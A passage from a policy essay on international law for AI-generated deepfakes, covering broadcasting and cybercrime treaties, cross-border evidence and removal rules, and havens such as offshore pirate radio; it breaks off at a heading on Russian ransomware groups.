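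In the 1980s the treaty's membership shifted toward the Soviet bloc. The United Nations' *International Convention concerning the Use of Broadcasting in the Cause of Peace* lists the Soviet Union's ratification in 1983, more than forty-six years after it signed. Bulgaria had joined in 1972, and Czechoslovakia, East Germany and Hungary joined in 1984. All five refused to let another party take them to court without their consent. The Soviet Union also claimed a right to "take any measures to preserve its interests". Britain replied that if this claim was meant to change the treaty's legal effect, it was incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose.

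Over the same few years the Netherlands, France, Australia and Britain left the treaty. France explained that its 1982 broadcasting law did not appear compatible with it. The law had ended the state's monopoly on programmes, and a government that no longer controls what its stations broadcast can't easily promise other countries that those stations will broadcast only the truth.

The treaty is still in force, and Russia is a party. Ukraine is not, so it cannot invoke Article 3 over the fabricated video in which President Zelensky appeared to call for surrender. Even if Ukraine joined, Russia's reservation would keep the dispute out of court.

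### Jamming and satellite television

The Soviet Union jammed foreign broadcasts without waiting for a treaty. It began with the Voice of America in 1948 and the BBC in 1949, and later jammed the American-funded stations Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty. Distant transmitters reflected noise off the upper atmosphere to cover large regions, while local transmitters covered the cities. Reception was often better in the countryside, so determined listeners went there.

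Jamming rose and fell with political events. Jamming of the BBC and the Voice of America eased in 1963, returned in 1968 when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, stopped in 1973 and resumed in 1980 during the strikes in Poland. Jamming of both ended in 1987, but Radio Liberty did not come through clearly until late 1988.

In 1950 the UN General Assembly condemned jamming as a denial of people's right to be fully informed. The same resolution asked governments to refrain from broadcasts that slandered other peoples, so even critics of jamming accepted that some broadcasts were wrong. For example, as Soviet tanks crushed the Hungarian uprising in November 1956, a Radio Free Europe programme implied that Western military help might arrive if the Hungarians held out. None came, and the station's review later criticised some of its broadcasts. Soviet officials could therefore point to a real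 harm, but their jammers also blocked accurate news. Jamming also broke the radio rules, regardless of what the foreign station broadcast.

Satellites threatened to make jamming much harder because they could send television straight into people's homes. In 1972 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty that would require the receiving country's consent to such broadcasts. The UN's committee on outer space works by consensus and could not reach one in ten years of talks, so supporters took the matter to the General Assembly, which adopted a set of principles on 10 December 1982 by 107 votes to 13, with 13 abstentions. A state planning a satellite television service for other countries was to notify them, consult any that asked, and begin only on the basis of an agreement.

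Many newly independent countries voted for the resolution because they feared that richer countries' television would swamp their own. The United States, Britain, West Germany and Japan voted against, mainly because a right to refuse a service would let governments censor it. The resolution was not binding, and several of the countries best able to run such satellites had opposed it. Satellite channels spread across borders in the 1990s, mostly without any such agreement.

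### The racism protocol

The drafters of the Budapest Convention faced the same problem with racist propaganda. Many delegations wanted the treaty to outlaw it, but others objected on free speech grounds. The United States could not have accepted such an offence, because its Constitution protects racist speech unless it amounts to something like a threat or incitement to immediate violence. The drafters instead put the offence in an additional protocol, which opened for signature in January 2003 and took effect in March 2006.

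Parties to the protocol must punish people who use computers to spread racist material to the public, to make racist threats or insults, or to deny or justify genocide. The definition of racist material includes "any image" that promotes hatred or violence against a group, so it covers an AI-generated video that does this, whether or not viewers believe it. Parties can opt out of much of this, including the whole offence of insult.

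The Council of Europe reminds countries joining the convention that joining the protocol is a separate step, and far fewer have taken it. The United States ratified the main convention in 2006 without the protocol. Its membership, even on those terms, was good for investigators because American companies hold so much of the world's electronic evidence. But someone who publishes racist material from the United States, lawfully under American law, has little to fear from the protocol.

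### The proposed protocol to the UN convention

The Budapest drafters moved the disputed offence into a protocol to win wider support for the treaty. In the UN negotiations, states that had failed to get content offences into the main text asked for a protocol so they could try again. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia had originally asked for offences such as extremism and "discrediting the authorities". Tennant (2024), in a brief for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime, a research group, wrote that a Russian-led bloc had come to support a protocol of "additional crimes" before negotiators had finished the convention.

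At the last negotiating session, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the text omitted the most dangerous crimes, beginning with terrorist and extremist ones. Other delegations had argued that existing agreements already covered these. The head of the Russian delegation replied that those agreements did not help against transnational, anonymous crimes, and accused the other side of double standards (UNODC, 2024). The resolution that adopted the convention in December 2024 also required the drafting committee to negotiate a protocol on additional offences.

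The committee has not yet begun work on the protocol. Its January 2026 meeting broke down over how far campaign groups, companies and academics could take part in the convention's work, and the chair postponed the protocol. The next session will run from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026). Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети и игровые чаты под прицелом ООН*, an article on a Russian security news site, notes that the parties can consider adopting a protocol only once sixty states have joined the convention, and only three have. The 2027 talks therefore matter mostly for what governments will agree to discuss.

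China submitted its proposals for a supplementary protocol in August. Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*, describe a list that ranges from terrorism and extortion to online gambling and intellectual property, and includes an offence of intentionally spreading false information using AI. Under the proposals, companies that provide advertising, technical support or payment services could be liable if they knew, or should have known, that criminals were using their services. China had also wanted the main convention to include an offence of spreading false information. Britain said at the time that the treaty's offences "should not undermine the exercise of freedom of expression or opinion", as quoted by The Record.

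Russia's draft, submitted in June, is broader. It covers terrorism, extremism, public disorder, arms and drug trafficking, encouraging suicide, misuse of personal data and criminal uses of AI. It also covers offences that Anjum and Abdalla describe as involving historical content and that Antipov lists as the rehabilitation of Nazism and the justification of genocide. A catch-all clause would preserve criminal liability for other intentional unlawful acts that people commit through computer systems and that cause substantial harm. In July a senior Russian prosecutor also asked for definitions relating to AI, according to the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ's report *Генпрокуратура предложила расширить в конвенции ООН перечень киберпреступлений* (2026).

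The 1936 broadcasting treaty required each government to restrain its own stations from harming foreigners. Under the proposed offences, a government would instead prosecute individuals, including those who spread falsehoods about that government, and could ask other countries for help. A state that made political deepfakes itself would have little to fear, since its own prosecutors would decide whether to bring charges.

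Other countries support parts of the Russian list. Many want more help against traffickers and people who recruit children online, and Brazil has raised the issue of violence against women and children through technology. But Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that Brazil also warned against including offences that lack sufficient agreement among states. The United States calls the discussion premature because states have not yet tested the convention.

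Other Western governments have set out conditions. The EU wants evidence of gaps first, and then wants only clearly defined offences specific to computers. Norway opposes new offences where technology does not materially change the nature, scale or impact of the conduct, or where existing agreements cover it. The United Kingdom would ask whether the convention is insufficient and whether other international agreements leave a genuine gap. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new treaty duties.

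These tests would exclude much of the Russian list, since states already have treaties on drugs, arms and the financing of terrorism. They work less well against the Chinese proposal on false information. AI does change the scale of the conduct, because one person can now produce thousands of convincing fakes, and neither cybercrime treaty makes political deception an offence. China could reasonably claim that its proposal meets both the Norwegian and the British tests. The main objection is that governments disagree about whether the conduct should be a crime. *UN cybercrime protocol talks expose disagreements*, published by CADE, a civil society project on digital policy, notes that national definitions of terrorism, extremism and unlawful speech differ widely. If Western governments object only that there is no evidence of a gap, their position will be weak once someone produces that evidence.

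### Foreign information manipulation

European governments are still working on the problem. A Council of Europe committee of experts concluded that a legal instrument on foreign information manipulation and interference is possible. Its study found gaps in how countries criminalise some of this conduct. It also considered prevention and education, and covered election interference, corruption and the malign use of AI, among other subjects. The Council of Europe (2026) reports that its crime committee approved the study on 27 March and sent it to the foreign ministers' meeting in Chisinau in May.

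The EU's diplomatic service, which popularised the term, defines such manipulation as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of behaviour that is manipulative, intentional and coordinated. The definition does not require the content to be false. A government that secretly pays for a thousand fake accounts to repeat an accurate but damaging story would be engaging in manipulation, while a citizen who posts a false story would not. If an offence were based on secrecy and foreign direction, courts would therefore not have to decide whether political claims are true. But the offence would not cover a domestic campaign that uses a deepfake openly, and investigators would have to prove a link to a foreign state, which is often the hardest part. A government can also use a vague test of foreign influence against newspapers and charities that receive money from abroad.

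### Should spreading AI-made political falsehood be a crime?

Supporters of an offence do not have to defend the Chinese or Russian wording. They can make a narrower argument:

1. Courts can identify some AI-made political recordings as false.
2. Some people spread such recordings knowing that they are false and intending the public to believe them.
3. The deception can cause serious harm.
4. An impartial judge will apply the offence.

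If all of this is true, political deception looks much like fraud, and states have good reason to punish it and help one another do so.

Opponents of rules against false content argue that falsity is hard to identify because political claims are often disputed, and that governments tend to treat their own version as the truth. In July 2022 a Moscow court sentenced Alexei Gorinov, a local councillor, to seven years in prison under Russia's new law on "knowingly false information" about its armed forces. He had said at a council meeting that children were dying in Ukraine.

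Whether a recording is forged is a much simpler question than whether a claim is false. To judge the Zelensky video, a court would only have to decide whether Zelensky spoke those words, not anything about the war. Some cases are awkward, such as a genuine speech that AI has translated into the speaker's own cloned voice. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a recording is fake, and politicians have an obvious motive to claim that genuine recordings are fake when they are embarrassing. But for most recordings, evidence can settle the question. The Chinese proposal gives up this advantage because it refers to false information in general. A court would have to rule on the truth of any claim written with a chatbot's help, though the same claim typed by hand would be outside the offence.

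Most people who share a political fake probably believe it, and those who know it is false are often anonymous or abroad. Because it is hard to prove what someone knew, lawmakers are tempted to accept a weaker standard. The 1936 treaty covered errors that the broadcaster "ought to" have known about, and China's text would hold service providers to what they "should have known". That standard gives companies a reason to drop lawful customers to be safe. A ban on "intentionally" spreading false information is also ambiguous, since it might require only that the person meant to post the item, not that they knew it was false.

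Supporters can reply that courts routinely infer knowledge from conduct in fraud cases. Courts could ask whether the defendant made the file, removed its label or posted it through invented identities. An offence that requires actual knowledge and a purpose to deceive spares people who were fooled and satirists who expect the audience to see the joke. That answers the objection, but the offence then reaches mainly the makers of fakes, who are the hardest people to find.

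Usually, nobody can show that a political fake caused serious harm. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a fabricated recording appeared to capture the opposition leader Michal Šimečka discussing how to rig the vote. His party lost, but it might have lost without the recording. Supporters of criminalising such fakes reply that the law punishes attempts, and that an offence could be limited to fakes that pose a concrete danger, such as a false order to evacuate or a false voting date.

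An American case shows that even this is not simple. In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer arranged automated calls in which a cloned voice of President Joe Biden urged New Hampshire Democrats to skip the state's primary and save their votes for November. The US communications regulator fined him $6 million. Kramer said he had wanted to warn people about AI. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, after his defence argued that the primary was a meaningless straw poll because the national party had not sanctioned it. Juries will sometimes reject such charges, but that is more a reason to define the harm carefully than to have no offence.

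The premise of an impartial judge is the weakest, because the government bringing the charge is often the subject of the fake or benefits from suppressing it. Human Rights Watch (2026) criticises a Chinese cybercrime bill that would ban publishing, for advertising revenue, information that "goes against social order and good custom". *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* (Pielemeier, Hickok and Anjum, 2026) describes broad content rules in Vietnam, Malaysia and Pakistan that governments can use against critics, and notes that some Southeast Asian states have helped one another to intimidate or extradite exiled dissidents. A shared offence would make such help easier by satisfying dual criminality.

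The UN convention already has safeguards. Countries may refuse a request that they believe is meant to punish someone for political opinions, but this protects an exile only if the host country is willing to refuse. Another clause forbids reading the convention as permission to suppress human rights, including free expression, and would also apply to a protocol. Iran forced a vote on deleting that clause in August 2024 and lost by 102 to 23. But governments disagree about what free expression allows. A draft published by UNODC (2023) shows that Egypt, Iraq, Malaysia and Iran wanted to add that states could restrict rights for reasons such as national security, public order or morals. The wording closely followed an existing human rights treaty, yet the United States, Canada, the EU and others wanted it removed, presumably because they expected some governments to apply it too broadly.

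A better reply is that some countries share an impartial court. During Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, the lawyer Sergey Salov handed out a few copies of a forged newspaper reporting that President Leonid Kuchma had died. A Ukrainian court convicted him of interfering with the election. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights found that Ukraine had violated his freedom of expression. He had not made the forgery, it was not clear that he knew it was false, and very few people had seen it. The judges considered knowledge and harm, as a careful deepfake law would require, and they did not answer to the Ukrainian government.

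Members of the Council of Europe could adopt a narrow offence of knowingly passing off a forged recording to mislead people about how to vote or how to stay safe, because the European Court of Human Rights could correct abuses. Russia has been outside the Council since 2022, and a UN protocol would have no equivalent court. The UN convention allows states to take disputes to the International Court of Justice, but any party can opt out of that provision, as the Soviet bloc did under the broadcasting treaty. Outside criticism would be a poor substitute for a court, since the draft rules for the convention's meetings would bar observers from referring to the situation in any particular country. Western governments would therefore be right to refuse even a carefully worded falsehood offence in a UN protocol.

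## Getting evidence and removals across borders

Even where two countries punish the same deepfake, prosecutors still have to prove who made it. The records that would show this usually belong to a company abroad, where the investigating police have no power to seize them. The victim mostly wants the deepfake removed. Requests for evidence and for removal both depend on companies in other countries, but they follow different rules and move at very different speeds.

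### A request for evidence, step by step

States ordinarily get evidence from abroad through mutual legal assistance, in which one state formally asks another to collect it. The Budapest Convention requires its parties to help one another "to the widest extent possible", as the Centre for Internet and Society's *International Cooperation in Cybercrime* notes.

Suppose a prosecutor in state Z, where the woman in the earlier example lives, wants to know who ordered the sexual deepfake of her from an app run by a company in state Y. The prosecutor writes up the facts, the law she thinks was broken and the records she needs, and has the file translated. She sends it to her country's central authority, usually the justice ministry, which forwards it to its counterpart in state Y. Officials there check that the request is complete and the case serious enough, and often that the act is a crime in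 both countries. They pass the file to a local prosecutor, who asks a judge for an order. The company hands over its records, which go back by the same route. If they contain only an internet address that belongs to a phone company in state X, the first prosecutor has to start again with state X.

*The mutual legal assistance provisions of the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime* (2014), a study by the Council of Europe's Cybercrime Convention Committee, found that replies to requests normally took six to 24 months, so two requests in a row could take one to four years. Investigators often gave up. Translations were slow, expensive and frequently poor. Some requests were too broad or failed the dual criminality test, and some states refused requests in cases they considered minor. Yet investigators most often wanted fairly simple data, known as "subscriber information", meaning the name, address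 and payment details behind an account.

Newer figures are scarce. Mutual legal assistance takes about ten months on average, and the EU's own streamlined request, the European Investigation Order, takes up to 120 days, according to European Commission figures cited in ComplexDiscovery's *Seven Days Out* (2026). But the Commission has quoted the ten-month average for years, so it is weak evidence of recent performance. Europol and Eurojust's *SIRIUS Electronic Evidence Situation Report 2025* describes the situation in 2024 as largely unchanged. Over half of all criminal investigations now include a cross-border request for electronic evidence, according to Eurojust's *Growing number of data requests and complex legal landscape among key challenges* (2026).

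Most states could not tell the committee how many requests they handled. Among those that could, Turkey sent 364 in 2012 and received 11, while Romania sent 284 and received 95. Japan sent one in 2013. The United States, where most of the large providers are based, reported receiving "hundreds". Police forces share information informally ten to fifty times as often as they use the formal procedure, but many courts will not accept that information as evidence.

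The committee had no overall figures for refusals or convictions. The Council of Europe's *Second Additional Protocol to the Cybercrime Convention* says only that a very small share of reported cybercrime leads to a prosecution or a court decision. Delays in getting evidence are one reason, along with anonymous offenders and overstretched police.

### Freezing the data

Providers may delete connection records within weeks or months, so the records may be gone before a prosecutor completes the full procedure. Under Article 29 of the Budapest Convention, she can ask state Y to make the company preserve specified data for at least 60 days while she prepares the formal request. The company does not hand over the data at this stage.

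She would send this request through the 24/7 network. Article 35 requires each party to have a contact point that can give immediate help at any hour, but their powers differ a good deal. In the 2014 study, Romania's could order preservation itself, while Turkey's had to pass requests to the justice ministry. The committee thought the network's role in mutual legal assistance was too limited.

Preservation is the most useful existing tool for deepfakes because it is quick and in force among more than eighty countries. But it may be unavailable for sexual deepfakes of adults. A nudified picture of an adult is not on the convention's list of offences, and for offences outside that list, a party may reserve the right to refuse preservation if it expects that the dual criminality requirement will prevent it from disclosing the data later.

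### Going straight to the company

Many police forces had tried contacting foreign companies directly, and the 2014 study found little agreement on whether this was allowed. Germany let its own prosecutors contact companies abroad but did not let foreign police contact German ones. In Switzerland, such contact could be a crime punishable by up to three years in prison, unless it fell under the convention's exception for voluntary consent. American law let companies voluntarily give foreign police subscriber data and traffic data (records of who communicated with whom and when), but not the content of messages.

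In December 2013 a New York judge issued a warrant for a Microsoft customer's e-mails in a drug case. Microsoft handed over the account data it held in the United States but not the e-mails, which it stored in Dublin. The government argued that Microsoft could retrieve them without leaving the country. Microsoft replied that the warrant did not apply outside the United States and that the government should ask Ireland for the e-mails. An appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016. In March 2018, while the case was before the Supreme Court, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires American providers to produce data they control wherever they store it. The Court then dismissed the case as moot.

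The CLOUD Act also lets the United States make agreements with other governments. American law generally forbids providers from giving the content of messages to a foreign government. An agreement lifts this ban, so the partner's authorities can send an order directly to an American company under their own law. The order must concern a serious crime and may not target Americans or people in the United States. The agreement with Britain took effect in October 2022 and the one with Australia in January 2024.

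The Justice Department told Congress in late 2024 that Britain had sent American companies more than 20,000 orders in about two years, while the United States had sent British companies fewer than a hundred. Nearly all the British orders were for live interception, which suggests that investigators mostly used them against organised crime and terrorism. The agreement between the two countries would help few deepfake victims. It covers crimes with a maximum sentence of at least three years, so it would help with fraud, but the offence of sharing intimate images that Britain created in 2023 carried at most two.

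Article 7 of the Second Additional Protocol to the Budapest Convention would let prosecutors in more countries order subscriber information directly from a company in another party's territory. If the company did not comply within 30 days, the prosecutor would have to go through the company's government, which would have up to 45 days to serve an order. The company would then have 20 days to produce subscriber information or 45 days to produce traffic data. The whole process would take about four months at most, still less than the six-month minimum the committee found normal. Getting the content of messages would still require mutual legal assistance, except in an emergency that threatens someone's life or safety.

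The Protocol needs five ratifications to take effect. By mid-November 2026, 52 countries had signed it, but only Serbia, Japan, Hungary and Costa Rica had ratified it. A fifth ratification could bring it into force within months. The United States has signed but not ratified it, and until it does, the Protocol will not cover orders to companies there, which hold much of the evidence.

The EU has gone furthest. Since 18 August 2026, a judicial authority in one member state has been able to order a provider in another to produce data within ten days, or eight hours in an emergency. CADE's *EU e-Evidence Regulation introduces new cross-border access rules* (2026) explains that the rules cover communications services, domain name services and some online and cloud services, and do not bind Denmark. The rules apply wherever the provider stores the data, and a company that fails to comply risks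 a penalty of up to 2% of its worldwide turnover, according to Orrick's *New EU Rules on Cross-Border Access to Electronic Evidence* (2026). Authorities can also order a provider to preserve data for 60 days, extendable by 30, according to McCann FitzGerald's *E-Evidence Regulation* (2026).

European prosecutors can request subscriber information for any crime. They can normally request traffic data and messages only if the crime carries a maximum prison sentence of at least three years or is on a short list that includes child sexual abuse. The EU's 2024 directive on violence against women requires member states to punish sharing sexual deepfakes, but the maximum sentence only has to be at least one year. In many of these cases, prosecutors will therefore be able to identify the account holder but not read the messages that show the person's intent.

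The EU's e-Evidence Regulation is in force, but not all governments are ready. In March 2026 the Commission sent formal notices to 22 member states that had not reported full implementation of the accompanying directive, which requires companies to appoint someone to receive evidence orders, according to ComplexDiscovery's *The EU's e-Evidence Framework Goes Live in August* (2026). On the day the rules took effect, Houthoff's *The EU e-Evidence Regulation enters into force* (2026) reported significant gaps in the Netherlands and many other countries. An EU order for the content of messages may also require American companies to hand over data that American law forbids them to disclose. The EU and the United States began negotiating a CLOUD Act agreement in 2019 to remove this conflict.

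| Tool | What it can obtain | Time | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | Any stored data, including messages | Usually 6 to 24 months, as of 2014 | In force among Budapest parties |
| Preservation request | Nothing yet, but it stops deletion | Data kept at least 60 days | In force among Budapest parties |
| Second Additional Protocol, direct order | Subscriber information | 30 days | One ratification short |
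| CLOUD Act agreement | Messages, other data and live interception | Set in each order | In force with Britain and Australia |
| EU production order | Subscriber information for any crime, other data for graver ones | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | In force except in Denmark |

Once in force, the UN Cybercrime Convention would extend mutual legal assistance, data preservation and a 24/7 contact network to countries outside the Budapest system. It has no equivalent to the Protocol's direct orders to service providers.

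### Who pays for the Budapest system

The Cybercrime Convention Committee depends on voluntary contributions because the Council of Europe's ordinary budget does not cover its meetings and other work. The parties to the convention agreed in 2013 to fund the committee jointly in this way. Most of the money now comes through the Octopus Project, which has ten donor countries and a budget of 10 million euros for 2021 to 2027 (Council of Europe, 2026). The United States, previously a major donor, paused its funding in January 2025 and lifted the pause in March.

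The Council of Europe's *Report on the 34th Plenary of the Cybercrime Convention Committee* (2026) warns that the project's money will run out by January 2027. The committee urged its members to contribute. If they did not, it planned to consider other ways of working in October 2026.

Funding for training police and judges is more secure, because the EU provides most of it. One global training project received another 7.7 million euros to continue until 2028. The Bucharest office that runs these projects also maintains the 24/7 network and organises its annual meetings. Romania provides the office's premises for free.

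The treaty's duties would still apply if funding lapsed, and national governments pay the officials who serve as contact points. But a prosecutor who needs help at night benefits from having met the person she is calling. The committee would also have less capacity at a time when the Protocol, if it takes effect, would give it more work. The sum in doubt, 10 million euros over seven years, is small for a system that more than eighty countries rely on.

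### Removal works to a different clock

In January 2024 a post on X with AI-generated sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours before the platform removed it. Even the EU's ten-day order would have been far too slow to limit the damage, and a request for mutual legal assistance would probably still have been awaiting translation when X removed the post.

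The American TAKE IT DOWN Act deals with removal separately from prosecution. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that mainly host users' content have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. They must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The victim identifies the image, states that she did not consent to its publication and signs the request. She does not need to know who posted it, and no court or foreign government has to approve. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, can take action against platforms that do not comply.

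The Act does not limit this right to Americans, so the woman in state Z could use it against an American platform even if her own country had no such law. But it covers only intimate images, not cloned voices or fake political speeches. It also would not have helped much with the Swift images, which did most of their damage well within 48 hours. Civil liberties groups worry that platforms will delete lawful pictures rather than investigate, since the Act gives the person who posted an image no formal way to contest a request.

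Convicting the offender and removing the pictures are separate tasks, and either can be the harder one. In Almendralejo, the children shared the pictures in messaging groups, so a rule for public platforms would have helped little, but the police could find the children without foreign help. When someone posts a deepfake anonymously on a large platform, the platform can remove it long before anyone finds the poster. Removal can also hinder the investigation, since a platform that quickly deletes an account may delete the records that identify its owner. Police should therefore send a preservation request on the day the victim asks for removal.

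The cybercrime treaties do little about removal. Both require parties to let investigators make data inaccessible as part of a search or seizure. The UN convention also has a clause on taking down child abuse material and intimate images, but it applies only as far as each country's law allows. In practice, removal depends on laws such as the American one, the EU's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act, and on how willing platforms are to comply.

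In 2019 the EU's highest court held that EU law did not prevent a national court from ordering Facebook to remove posts worldwide. The case concerned insulting posts about the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek. Such orders are useful against sexual deepfakes, but a government could claim the same power to remove satire it disliked in other countries. States agree more widely about intimate images than about insults, so worldwide removal of intimate images is easier to justify.

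Some removals don't depend on law. StopNCII, run by a British charity, lets a victim create a digital fingerprint of an intimate image on her device. Participating companies search for matching files without receiving the picture from her. A heavily edited copy may not match, and a website that makes money from such material has no reason to join. It may also not answer a foreign regulator, especially if its own government ignores the problem.

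### The human-rights objections

Mutual legal assistance is slow partly because a second government examines each request. Human-rights groups and technology companies fear that wider evidence sharing will remove that check where it matters most, and they direct most of their criticism at the UN convention.

Critics object to the duty to help with evidence of any "serious crime" because each state sets its own sentences and can bring almost any offence above the four-year threshold. The Russian law that put the councillor Alexei Gorinov in prison would easily qualify. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that one civil society group called the cooperation rules a "blank check for surveillance abuses". Critics fear that governments will use the rules to pursue exiled dissidents, particularly through smaller or weaker states.

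Pielemeier and colleagues also object that the treaty lacks dual criminality provisions and sets a high threshold for refusing to cooperate. The first point is overstated, because Article 40 lets a state decline when the act is not a crime under its own law. The more serious problem is that the state does not have to decline. A government that wants to help a friendly regime catch a critic may do so even if the critic has done nothing illegal where he lives. A party can also pass on information without being asked, so there is no request to refuse.

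Secrecy makes abuse harder to detect. A company may have to keep a preservation order confidential, and the convention does not require anyone to tell the person whose data the authorities collect. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo reply that confidentiality is normal before a trial. They are right, since a suspect who learns of a request may destroy evidence. But the person at risk then usually can't object in time and has to rely on officials to notice that a request is political.

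Supporters of the convention can point to several safeguards besides its rule on political opinions. Article 24 lists judicial or other independent review, a right to an effective remedy and proportionality, and applies them both to domestic investigations and to help given to foreign states. Article 36 lets a state refuse to transfer personal data if the transfer would break its own data protection law. A state may also refuse a request that would harm its essential interests.

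These provisions go further than those of earlier UN crime treaties, and a country with independent courts can use them to refuse bad requests. The UN human rights office objected that Article 24 leaves states to decide when and how to apply its safeguards. An exile in Germany is probably fairly safe from a request to Germany, but less safe if his phone company, hotel or employer keeps records in a third country whose government is willing to cooperate. The convention will not cover data that American companies hold in the United States as long as the United States stays out of it.

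The Budapest system is more selective about its members. Even so, a few of them, including Turkey and the Philippines, told the committee for its 2014 study that some evidence requests concerned defamation or libel.

Direct orders raise a different worry because they leave review to a company's lawyers, who are a poor substitute for a foreign judge. The Second Additional Protocol addresses this with detailed rules on the use of personal data, though privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation consider them too weak. The EU normally requires an issuing authority that demands traffic data or messages to notify the other member state. That state then has ten days to object, or 96 hours in an emergency. No notice is necessary if the crime took place in the issuing state and the suspect lives there.

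Quick access to subscriber information for offences that both countries punish is the most useful reform for victims of deepfakes, and one of the least intrusive. The UN convention's "serious crime" rule helps them less because it leaves out many laws on intimate images. It would, however, cover insulting a president where that offence carries a four-year sentence.

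## Havens: states outside the treaties and states that do not act

Evidence orders and extradition requests achieve nothing unless an official in the other country acts on them. A haven is a territory from which people can harm others abroad because the authorities there cannot or will not stop them. Some havens have stayed out of the cybercrime treaties, but others have joined them.

### Why a state does not act

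Some states are unable to act. In 2000 the Philippines had no computer crime law under which to charge the author of ILOVEYOU. In eastern Myanmar, armed groups hold much of the land along the Thai border, where many of the country's scam centres stand. A treaty can help a government that lacks laws or trained police, but it can't give a government control of its territory.

Other states have the laws and the police but do not use them. Their governments may gain nothing from protecting foreigners, as in the earlier example of a country whose deepfake fraud harms only people abroad. Prosecutors may also fear a powerful local business. These states tend to act only when inaction starts to harm their own interests.

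A few states profit from the offences or direct them. North Korea's hackers, for example, steal cryptocurrency for their government. Such a state is unlikely to hand over evidence, just as a government that jams its neighbours' radio signals is unlikely to help them find the transmitter.

Countries often fit more than one of these descriptions, because one ministry may want to act while officials in another take a share of the profits. Cambodia reported nearly 30,000 arrests in its campaign against online scams, including those of 15 senior officials and law enforcement officers (Deccan Chronicle, *Cambodia Shuts Over 700 Cyberscam Locations*, 2026).

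### Treaty membership is a poor guide

The Philippines had been a party to the Budapest Convention for six years when police raided a scam compound behind the town hall of Bamban, north of Manila, in March 2024. A court later sentenced the town's former mayor, Alice Guo, to life in prison for human trafficking. Sri Lanka has been a party since 2015. *Cambodia's Scam Crackdown Has Failed to Stop the Industry's Global Spread* (Le, 2026) reports that Sri Lankan police arrested more than 1,000 foreigners for alleged cybercrime in the first months of 2026, and that researchers said weak enforcement had helped attract the gangs.

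Some states outside the convention cooperate well. Ireland signed it in 2002 and had not ratified it two decades later, but during the Microsoft case it told the American courts that it would consider a request for the e-mails stored in Dublin as quickly as possible. Neither China nor Cambodia is a party, but the two have an extradition treaty, and Cambodia has sent several alleged scam bosses to China.

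Russia proposed the UN Cybercrime Convention and signed it in Hanoi, and it is also the best-known haven for ransomware groups. Once the convention is in force, Russia could still keep a suspect at home by referring his case to its own prosecutors, and nothing in the treaty can make them pursue the case seriously. The United States, which has brought many of the cases against Russian hackers, has not signed and so could not use the convention to ask for such a prosecution.

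Treaty membership still matters because a state that wants to help can do so faster when the procedures already exist, but it is a poor guide to whether a state wants to help.

### The broadcasting ships

In the 1950s and 1960s, European governments faced a haven that belonged to no state, the high seas. In August 1958 Radio Mercur began to broadcast pop music and advertisements to Denmark from a ship anchored outside Danish waters. Danish radio was a public monopoly without advertising, so a commercial station could not lawfully operate on land. Radio Nord followed off Sweden, Radio Veronica off the Netherlands and, at Easter 1964, Radio Caroline off the east coast of England. By 1966 about ten stations were broadcasting from ships and abandoned wartime sea forts to millions of listeners in Britain.

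On the high seas, normally only the state whose flag a ship flies may board it. Most countries around the North Sea claimed just three nautical miles of territorial water, and the owners of offshore radio stations registered their ships in places such as Panama. The Radio Regulations already banned broadcasting from ships outside national territories, but they left enforcement to the flag state, and cancelling a ship's registration did not stop its broadcasts.

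The governments therefore targeted people on shore. The Council of Europe's *European Agreement for the Prevention of Broadcasts* (1965) required each party to punish anyone who set up or ran an offshore station, and anyone who knowingly helped it. Help included providing or repairing equipment, delivering supplies, carrying people or goods to the ship, ordering or producing material for broadcast, and selling advertising. Helping a ship in distress was exempt. The agreement applied if people in a party's territory could receive the broadcasts, so a government did not have to show that the station caused interference. The agreement allowed no reservations.

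Britain declared on signing that it meant to stop bulk supplies such as diesel oil and did not intend to prosecute a shopkeeper who sold a crew member a packet of cigarettes, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *European Agreement for the prevention of broadcasts*. The distinction is useful for any law against helpers, since almost every offender also buys ordinary things from people who have no part in the offence.

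The agreement had one large gap. It required a party to punish its nationals for what they did on its own territory or at sea, but not in another country. Britain did not have to prosecute a Briton who loaded a supply boat in a Spanish port, and Spain did not join until 1988.

#### What ended the broadcasts

The Nordic countries passed matching laws against offshore radio stations in 1962, before any treaty existed, and most of the Scandinavian ships stopped broadcasting that summer. Britt Wadner kept Radio Syd on the air off southern Sweden until 1966 and went to prison for it.

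Britain's own law took effect on 15 August 1967, two months before the agreement entered into force. Most of the remaining British stations had closed by the previous day. Radio Caroline carried on from two ships, with an office in Amsterdam, but struggled to find advertisers. In March 1968 the Dutch company that supplied the ships towed both away over unpaid bills.

Governments also began to offer what the ships had offered. The BBC opened a pop station, Radio 1, in September 1967 and hired many of the pirates' presenters, and licensed commercial stations followed in Britain in 1973. Judging by the dates, these changes probably did not end the practice. The British pirate stations had already closed when Radio 1 went on the air. In the Netherlands, the public broadcasters opened a pop channel in 1965, but Radio Veronica stayed at sea for another nine years. It stopped on 31 August 1974,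 just before a Dutch law made it illegal to help the station. The Netherlands had signed the agreement in 1965 but did not ratify it until August 1974.

Licensing probably did more to keep the stations from coming back, since few investors would pay for a ship once they could apply for a licence. Caroline, the exception, returned in 1972. It moved its official base to Spain after the Dutch law took effect and broadcast with interruptions until 1990, relying partly on enthusiasts who ignored the law. In 1989 Dutch officials boarded its ship with British officials present and removed equipment. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which was not yet in force then, allows a country that receives unauthorised broadcasts from the high seas to arrest the people responsible.

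### Ransomware groups in Russia

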